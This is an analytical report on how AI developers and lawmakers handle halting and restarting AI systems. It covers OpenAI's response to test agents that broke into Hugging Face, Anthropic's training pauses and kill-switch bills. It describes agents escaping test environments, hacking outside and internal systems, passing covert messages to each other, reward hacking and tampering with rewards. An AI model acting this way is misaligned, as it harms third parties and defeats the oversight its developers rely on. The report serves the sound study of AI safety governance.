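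Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had interrupted and restarted the same kind of tests days earlier.

OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its technical report on the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to one of the tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had compromised it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

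The repair covered only what the responders had found. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the response didn't realise that agents had been leaving each other messages on that service, although the internal team had seen some of this in May. The staff at Salem had the crucial printout but misread it, whereas the people who decided what to repair at OpenAI didn't have the team's observation. A post-trip review like the one the NRC asked for might have given it to them. OpenAI's post doesn't name anyone who approved the restart.

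### What OpenAI stopped after the attack

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the test runs, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. By the next day the company had blocked the test entirely. It recorded the family of research models mainly responsible as shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version.

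In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls that would slow its research, but it didn't announce a suspension. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account four weeks later. Immediately after the incident, the company had paused its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some needed only the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

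OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused part of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but later described the pause as following the attack. Unless the reason for a halt is known, nobody can check before restarting whether it still applies.

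The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. On 26 August OpenAI was still using smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run two days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The post doesn't state who approved the restart or what results the smaller runs had to produce.

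Starting with smaller runs can also hide a fault. OpenAI found that the longer agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the unauthorised messaging. A small trial that also gave them less time could miss this behaviour, just as Summer Yue's trial on a small test inbox missed a fault.

### Pausing only part of the work on Astra

Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stronger security controls and continued the rest. The controls included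 isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better protection for the model's weights, and monitoring.

By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, but OpenAI still had to move a significant number of jobs to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first.

This resembles an emergency stop that covers one section of a production line. Its advantage is that the reason for the halt also sets the condition for ending it, so a job may resume once it meets the controls. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no such condition in June. But OpenAI described the controls only in general terms and judged for itself whether each job met them.

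Most of the controls also limit what Astra can reach but don't show whether it would try to do harm. OpenAI tested that separately by giving models the hardest hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, although OpenAI designed the test around an attack it already knew about. On 1 September, 25 days after announcing the pause, the company concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

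### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI now uses AI monitors that read its models' reasoning and check their actions. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI says people carry it out. The company is also working on a way to end tests if nobody responds to the page.

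The rule makes stopping the default. On 27 June the responders knew the alert was real but didn't think it justified a halt. If the new rule had applied to that alert, they would have had to pause the test. On 19 July a 30-minute limit could have stopped the runs about five hours sooner, if responders had known by then which runs to stop.

OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for staff. In a letter to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, it said it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar's reply (2026) dates the letter to 31 August, but The Next Web (2026) reported that it was sent on 2 September. The 30-minute limit appears in OpenAI's August publications but not in Reuters' account of the letter.

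Neither Reuters nor Casar mentions anyone who would authorise a restart after an automatic shutdown. Casar called OpenAI's response insufficient and listed the questions it had left unanswered, but none of them was about restarting. On 26 August, seven weeks after the restart of 7 July, OpenAI had itself promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but it hadn't publicly named who would approve a restart. Its technical report also lists approving restoration among the decisions for which it still has to clarify responsibility.

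If the monitor pauses a customer's Astra task in ChatGPT or in the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before it continues. A task run through the programming interface simply stops. The user knows what the task is for but also wants it finished. OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work, so users may come to treat its pauses as false alarms, as some train drivers did with their emergency brakes.

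### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic had intervened in its own training twice before the summer. It described both cases on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about six months after the first intervention.

In February, while training a model called Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without properly doing the task. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned this behaviour.

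Anthropic also changed the training environments, which are the tasks and the programs that score them, so that the model wouldn't learn the same behaviour again. Knight Capital skipped this half of the repair when it went back to its old software. Some of the behaviour may have developed before anyone noticed it, though, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it made sure the checkpoint was early enough.

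In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month, but did not halt training. Staff had been producing environments faster than they could check them, and the company had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the software behind the environments and its process for reviewing them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from tasks that the model could cheat on to tasks that didn't work. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and receive a new certification before it could enter another training run.

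Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

To test whether flawed environments matter, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. None of the comparison models, which included several that Anthropic had released, misbehaved as much. This supports the decision to repair the environments. But the experiment concentrated flawed environments in one model's training, so it doesn't show how much harm a smaller share would do.

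### Anthropic's summer pauses

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks.

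Before restarting its own tests, the company built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched records of recent tests for earlier escapes and moved the riskiest tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers had to adopt new practices, including checking before every test that the environment is sealed and making sure that the task can be solved. OpenAI's experience supports the second requirement, since 93% of the tasks its agents discussed in their messages were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

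By 31 August most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending a newer version of the classifier. The company published these conditions but did not say who decided that an environment had met them.

The public learned of these pauses late. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasted this with the company's earlier argument that it had no immediate need to pause.

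### The companies' safety frameworks

The major developers also publish frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's leaders, reviews those safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices.

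By that logic, the leadership would decide when the paused work on Astra could resume. But the framework's levels depend on a model's capabilities, and OpenAI shut down its research model because of how it had behaved. The promise of clearer rules suggests that the company's existing procedures hadn't settled who approves a restart in such a case. OpenAI also plans to revise the framework.

Anthropic's framework used to have a firmer rule. The company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. This implied that development could resume once the protections were ready. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

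The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be right, but the same argument gives a paused company a reason to resume before it is ready.

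Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also ties protective measures to levels of capability. The company's web page *Frontier Safety* describes involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". According to an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the governance section is thin and the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. If so, Google DeepMind would probably also decide for itself when to end a halt.

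### Whether the company should decide

Developers have good reasons to keep control of small restarts. An outsider would probably not have noticed Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer", or known which checkpoint to go back to. If every rollback needed official consent, engineers might put up with odd behaviour to avoid the delay. A regulator would also have more restarts than it could evaluate, as the NRC once did. And a company can sort hundreds of jobs into safe and unsafe far faster than a government department could. One department took 18 days to deal with two versions of one model.

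But a company's knowledge helps only if it reaches the person who decides, and it apparently didn't at OpenAI on 7 July. A company also has a lot to gain from resuming. Nolan reported that both developers were preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings at the time of the pauses. They were also competing for customers, so each week without training could put one of them behind.

The company also produces most of the evidence. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. But for its investigation, OpenAI had used what it knew about the attack to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current monitors include those improvements, their ability to catch this attack is weaker evidence that they would catch a different one.

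Outside review can help, but here it mostly came after the restarts. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings on the OpenAI agents on 26 August, after OpenAI's two-week training pause had ended. The large run restarted two days later, though OpenAI doesn't describe the review as a condition for restarting it. Anthropic had resumed most of its training while METR's review of the company was still being planned.

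Casar also objected that OpenAI had picked the reviewers and given them only six days of supervised access. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' activity in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Someone deciding whether to restart would want to know about both.

One compromise would let a company handle faults confined to its own training, as Anthropic did in February, but require an outside reviewer to see the evidence before the company restarts a system that has harmed somebody else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable instead of ad hoc. Anthropic's own policy moves towards this by recommending that third parties eventually judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, but it doesn't require Anthropic to wait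 for their approval in the meantime.

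## What AI laws and bills say about resuming after a halt

OpenAI and Anthropic could decide for themselves when to resume because no law required them to ask anyone. Lawmakers in several countries have begun to regulate how AI systems stop, but they have written very little about how to restart them. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found no rule on who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need, though this result depended partly on which instruments he chose.

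### How Perez chose and counted the forty

He included laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. He left out laws about an older activity that now involves AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a kind of output, such as deepfakes. He doesn't claim to cover every country, and he thinks the list is probably incomplete even by his own criteria.

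An instrument counted as having a binding stop requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, required a private party to halt a system, or required a system's builders to make a halt possible. An order to end a violation also counted if obeying it might mean withdrawing the system. Cutting off a single user did not count, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

Seven of the forty met this test: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly act on a service or its use. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

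Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez groups in one row of his table because they address the same problem. Counting them as one would raise the share with a binding stop requirement from about 18% to 25%.

That doesn't affect the finding about restarts, but Perez's selection rules might, because restart rules tend to be in the law of a particular industry. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX under aviation law, and lockout is part of workplace safety law. If a state has set conditions for returning a suspended driverless taxi to the road, they are probably in the kind of vehicle code that Perez excluded. His survey therefore shows that laws written for AI lack a restart rule, but some AI systems may still be subject to one under other laws.

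Perez's table records who may halt a system and what the halt affects, but has no column for resumption, so this finding rests on his reading of the texts. He reprints the halting provisions of the seven binding instruments, so the most important part is easy to check. Several imply a condition for resuming, such as correcting a violation, but none names anyone who must confirm that the condition is met.

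One reason for the gap may be that few harmful systems have been stopped. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and the results show a stop in only 241, about a fifth. Lawmakers looking at that record would probably worry first about getting systems to stop.

### A stop button without a rule on release

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. It divides these duties between the provider (the firm that supplies a system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The July 2026 amendments delayed the main requirements for AI in machines until 2 August 2028, so some of the duties described here may not be binding yet.

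Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. EU machinery law also requires a stop button, and adds that releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. The AI Act has no such rule, so a provider could arguably comply with a button that halts the system only while the overseer holds it down.

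The Act doesn't define "safe state", though one could argue that a system able to restart by itself never reached one. Recital 73, part of the Act's introductory text, calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override. That counts against an agent that could cancel its own halt, although recitals only guide how courts interpret the binding articles.

Machinery law fills the gap for a robot arm, but not for software that screens job applications.

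### When the company stops its own system

Article 20 applies when a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell its distributors and deployers. This implies that the system may return only once it complies again, but the provider decides whether it does. If the repair substantially modifies the system, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out that check too.

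Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. The article doesn't specify what ends the suspension.

Suppose a bank suspends a system that scores loan applications because it has begun rejecting nearly everyone from one district. The provider replies that it has adjusted the model. Under Article 26(5), the bank could resume immediately, without waiting for the authority to answer. It would probably have to trust the provider that the problem is fixed, since deployers generally can't inspect the model. Other banks may have kept using the same system throughout.

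Perez proposes giving deployers access to the provider's records of its tests on the system. He also wants credible evidence from a deployer to trigger an official evaluation, after which the authority must give a reasoned decision by a deadline. He designed these changes mainly to improve the decision to stop, but they would also help with the restart. The bank could compare the provider's reply with the provider's earlier tests, and would know when to expect the authority's decision.

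### When an EU authority orders the halt

National market surveillance authorities, which police the products on sale in their countries, have stronger powers. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. The Act calls these measures provisional but sets no test that a repaired system must pass before the authority lifts them. The European Commission can review whether a national measure was justified, which may correct a mistaken halt but doesn't establish whether a repair has worked.

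Article 82 covers a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The company must make sure that the system "no longer presents that risk". This is a sensible condition and the closest the Act comes to a restart condition, but Article 82 doesn't require a list of the work needed or name anyone to certify that the danger has gone. The 737 MAX was in a similar position, since it had passed certification with its flaw, and the FAA listed the work needed to make it safe in a document that airlines and the public could read.

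Article 93(1)(c) allows the Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article sets no conditions for the model's return. If the Commission had used this power against Fable 5 without telling Anthropic how to get the model back, Anthropic might have known as little about that as it did under the American order.

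### Korea and Vietnam

Article 60 of South Korea's older law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The article doesn't specify who may end the shutdown. If two agencies request one for different reasons, it's unclear whether the first to be satisfied could end it. ISO settled the equivalent problem for machines in 1996 by requiring workers to release every pressed button.

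The newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister, after an investigation, order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that corrects the violation can presumably carry on, but the provision doesn't require it to wait for the minister to confirm the correction.

Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and state agencies may require a suspension, a recall or a reassessment. A reassessment could provide good evidence for ending a suspension, but the law doesn't make it a condition for doing so. A company may therefore be able to resume without passing a reassessment if no agency has asked for one.

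### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

No American law written for AI gives a public authority the power to halt a running system. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. In the U.S. House of Representatives bill, as Lieu's office published it shortly before he introduced it, a halt would go as follows:

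1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means that an AI system has interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hidden its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, escaped its operator's control, or behaved in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage.
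2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry, the data recorded while it ran. It notifies users as far as practicable and confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
4. The department verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review.
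5. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
6. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary doesn't answer, that counts as a refusal.
7. The company has 60 days from the order to seek review by the federal appeals court in Washington.

The duty to preserve evidence would help with a restart, because investigators could study the model that failed instead of a repaired version. But the bill doesn't require anyone to study that evidence before the model restarts. The audit also covers only the halt, so the department could verify that a model was off without learning what had gone wrong.

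### How a shutdown order would end

The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resumption, as Perez also points out. The Secretary could presumably withdraw an order with as little explanation as Lutnick gave when he withdrew the export controls on Anthropic's models. The department would have to report to Congress each order, the incident behind it and the actions it required, but not the conditions for lifting it. Nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence for a restart.

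Reconsideration helps a company that thinks the order was a mistake more than one that needs time for a repair. If Anthropic had received its June order under this bill, it would have had until the evening of 14 June to petition. It would have had an answer by 19 June, with silence counting as a refusal. But the government did not lift the controls until 30 June, after a repair, and the petition deadline would have passed 16 days before that.

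Anthropic could still have gone to court until 11 August. But a court usually reviews whether the agency was entitled to make the order. A company may have to accept that the order was lawful but still need someone to agree that the danger is over.

Counting silence as refusal works like the circuit in an emergency stop button, where a broken wire stops the machine. If officials are overwhelmed or a file gets lost, a dangerous model stays off. But a company that gets no answer doesn't learn what it would have to fix, and the department is under no pressure to give one. The bill could keep the rule and also require the Secretary to give written reasons for every refusal.

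The bill's penalties would discourage companies from restarting without permission. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, or about $1.4 million a day. At the maximum fine, a company near that threshold would lose far more by restarting than by waiting, although the fine would matter less to the largest developers.

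A company that halts its own model without being ordered to could restart it whenever it liked. It would have 15 days to report a covered incident, so it could stop, make a repair and resume before the department knew anything had happened. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July within two days of discovering that agents had compromised one of its services. A company could do much the same under the EU AI Act, which sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents.

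### Would the bill have covered the summer's halts?

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, presented the bill as a response to the problems behind the Commerce Department's order and the attack on Hugging Face in June and July, but the bill might not have applied to either event.

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. Lawyers could argue that the attack stopped being a test once the agents reached another company's computers. The June jailbreak fits the definition even less well, because a person had prompted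 the model past its safeguards, the model had not escaped anyone's control, and the government had not shown that any damage followed.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it, this time as a member of the House Democratic leadership. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. President Trump had said he would veto their bills if that happened, but AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties have found some agreement.

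A second bill has also stalled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes the Republican senator John Kennedy's plan to make developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy then tried and failed to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat.

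### A chatbot that waits for a moderator

A California bill that did not become law came closer to a complete restart rule, but for a much smaller halt. Assembly Bill 1988, known as the PAUSE Act, concerned companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. If a user made two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote, in context, and decided what to do.

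It specified both who decides and what evidence that person must look at, which none of Perez's forty instruments does. It also kept the conversation stopped until somebody had considered the case, no matter how much time had passed.

Under the bill, the moderator would have been an employee or agent of the company running the chatbot. The company would have had a commercial interest in resuming the conversation, and no outsider would have checked the decision. A moderator reviewing hundreds of conversations in a shift could also develop approval fatigue.

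Waiting can also do harm here, because a person who has just confided in a chatbot and suddenly gets no reply may feel worse. The bill partly addressed this by forbidding the operator to describe the pause as a punishment. A quick review would help more, but it would require moderators on duty all night.

### Orders that expire unless someone renews them

Perez proposes a different kind of emergency order, addressed to the companies whose infrastructure an agent depends on, such as those that rent out computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to its tools. An agency could order them to interrupt a particular activity where this was necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons, the conditions for resumption and who may certify that those conditions are met. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary.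 Anyone affected could seek prompt review.

Lutnick's June order applied until further notice, and he had no deadline for explaining why it should continue. Under Perez's proposal, the agency would have to justify the halt again or let it end. The table compares what happens under several arrangements if no one acts.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop on a machine | The machine stays stopped | Someone who resets it and then starts it |
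| Shutdown order under H.R. 9917 | The order stays in force | The Secretary or a court |
| Perez's expiring order | The order lapses | The agency, by renewing it |
| 15-minute halt on a stock market | Trading resumes | The exchange, by delaying the auction |
| Chip that needs renewed authorisation | The chip stops | Whoever issues the authorisation |

An order that lapses on a set date conflicts with the half of the machinery rule that keeps a machine stopped until a person deliberately resets it. The order can end without anyone looking at the system.

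The other half of the rule, that a reset must not start the machine, can still hold. An order prohibits the company from running its system, so when the order lapses, the company may run it again but doesn't have to. If the system is properly off, it stays off until someone starts it.

Whether this works depends on how the companies carry out the order. Suppose an agency orders a firm that carries the payment agent's requests to block them for seven days, and an engineer sets the block to end automatically after that time. The agent's program keeps retrying all week. When the block ends, the program's next request goes through and payments resume without anyone having decided that they should.

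The order only removed a legal prohibition, but the end time on the block acted as a start command. To prevent this, the order should require a block with no end time, so that a person has to remove it after the order lapses. The company should also have to shut down the agent's program during the halt and start it again separately.

### If the order expires before the repair is finished

Perez would have each order state both an expiry date and conditions for resumption, but he doesn't explain what happens if the date arrives before the conditions are met. A legislature would have to decide whether the conditions still apply after that date. If they don't, the company could resume with the fault still there, and the conditions would matter only to a company that wants to resume early. If they do, the halt would continue past its expiry date.

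A law could make the length of a halt order depend on what the agency has established. In the first few days, nobody may know whether the system has a fault, and a short expiry keeps a mistaken halt from continuing through neglect. Once the agency has demonstrated a specific fault, the order could last until the certifier confirms that the repair works. The certifier would need a deadline and a duty to give reasons, or the company could wait as long as it might under H.R. 9917.

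Renewal also requires evidence, and the company holds most of it. An agency that can't examine the model may be unable to show that the danger continues, so a company could benefit from cooperating slowly. Perez wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings, which would reduce this problem.

He doesn't propose a particular certifier. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and they might be able to fill the role. They would have a right to publish and the same access as employees, so they would already know the system when it failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the arrangement, but Perez points out that it would rest on contracts, not law. If a company could end the contract, the certifier might hesitate to keep the company's most profitable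 model switched off.

An agent may also depend on several firms. Perez would require them to agree, before the agent goes into use, on an interruption plan that binds every party needed to stop it. The plan could also set the order in which they lift their blocks. For the payment agent, the bank should probably restore access last, after the other firms have confirmed that no old requests are still waiting.

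### Chips that need permission to keep running

Perez cites two proposals for building the control into the processors that run AI models. In a 2024 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested a security module that ties a chip's operation to a licence key, which somebody has to renew periodically. In 2025, James Petrie and Aarne described chip software that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. No law in Perez's survey applies this kind of control to chips.

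Such a chip would stop unless someone acted to keep it running, whereas a normal emergency stop has to be triggered. That could help if a company refused to halt its model or had lost control of it. Perez cautions that how well the system works depends on who decides on renewals and what evidence they see.

It would also be slow as an emergency stop. If keys last 30 days and a danger appears at a random time, a regulator who refuses the next renewal would wait an average of 15 days for the chip to stop, and up to 30. One-day keys would cut the average wait to 12 hours, but if the system that issues them failed, every chip relying on it would stop within a day, including those running harmless work.

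A key applies to a chip, but the fault is usually in a model or an agent. The same chips may run the faulty agent in the morning and serve a hospital in the afternoon, so withholding their keys would stop both uses. The faulty agent might still move to other chips whose keys were valid.

Renewing a key after a halt is a kind of reset, and it could easily start the agent as well. If the agent's job is still in an orchestrator's queue, the job may run as soon as the chip works again. The company would therefore need a separate stop on the agent. Because nearly all renewals would be routine, the officials granting them could develop approval fatigue.

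### The harm of staying stopped

A latched stop is easy to defend when only production is lost, but harder when hospitals, banks or utilities depend on the halted system. Kill-switch orders have already raised worries among businesses about continuity, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

H.R. 9917 takes some account of this. When writing rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. But the section on emergency orders only requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, and doesn't mention the harm the halt itself might do. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have explicitly required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account the risk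 of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The harm from a halt also tends to grow over time. Hospital staff may manage without an AI triage system for an afternoon, but after three days they are tired and the queue is longer. So the pressure to restart rises whether or not there is better evidence that restarting is safe.

A fallback can give an operator more time to make sure a fault is gone before restarting. Suppose that keeping a bank's payment system off costs its customers $1 million a day, and that restarting it with the fault still present would cost them $50 million a day. On average, restarting is better only if the chance that the fault remains is below 2%, since 2% of $50 million is $1 million. If staff can process the most urgent payments by hand, the cost of staying stopped might fall to $200,000 a day, and the bank could then wait until the chance was below 0.4%.

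In practice, nobody knows these figures precisely, and the halt and a faulty restart may hurt different people. An average is also a poor guide if the worst outcome is irreversible. Even so, organisations with a working fallback can demand stronger evidence before they restart.

Perez would turn this into a legal duty. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep up a minimum service while the AI is off, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Rules for each sector would set that minimum. According to Perez, existing American rules on business continuity require plans for emergencies and recovery, but not the ability to deliver the service without AI. He also recommends keeping essential records offline, where an agent can't alter them, and testing that staff can restore them.

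The duty would be expensive, because staff who rarely do a job by hand need training and practice. For a small hospital, it might remove much of the saving that made AI attractive. The expense may be justified for triage, but less so for scheduling meetings. That is a good reason to limit the duty to a defined minimum.

A partial restart, like the early return of Mythos 5 to approved organisations, can also reduce the harm. An authority could let a hospital resume one low-risk use of a halted model, with staff checking each result, while its other uses stayed off.

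Under H.R. 9917, however, the hospital couldn't formally ask for that. The AI company would have to notify the hospital of the order where practicable, but only the company could petition the Secretary or seek review in the appeals court. Perez's proposal gives prompt review to affected parties, which could include the hospital. The hospital would know best how the halt was affecting its patients, but it would still need the developer or an outside evaluator to show that the limited use was safe.
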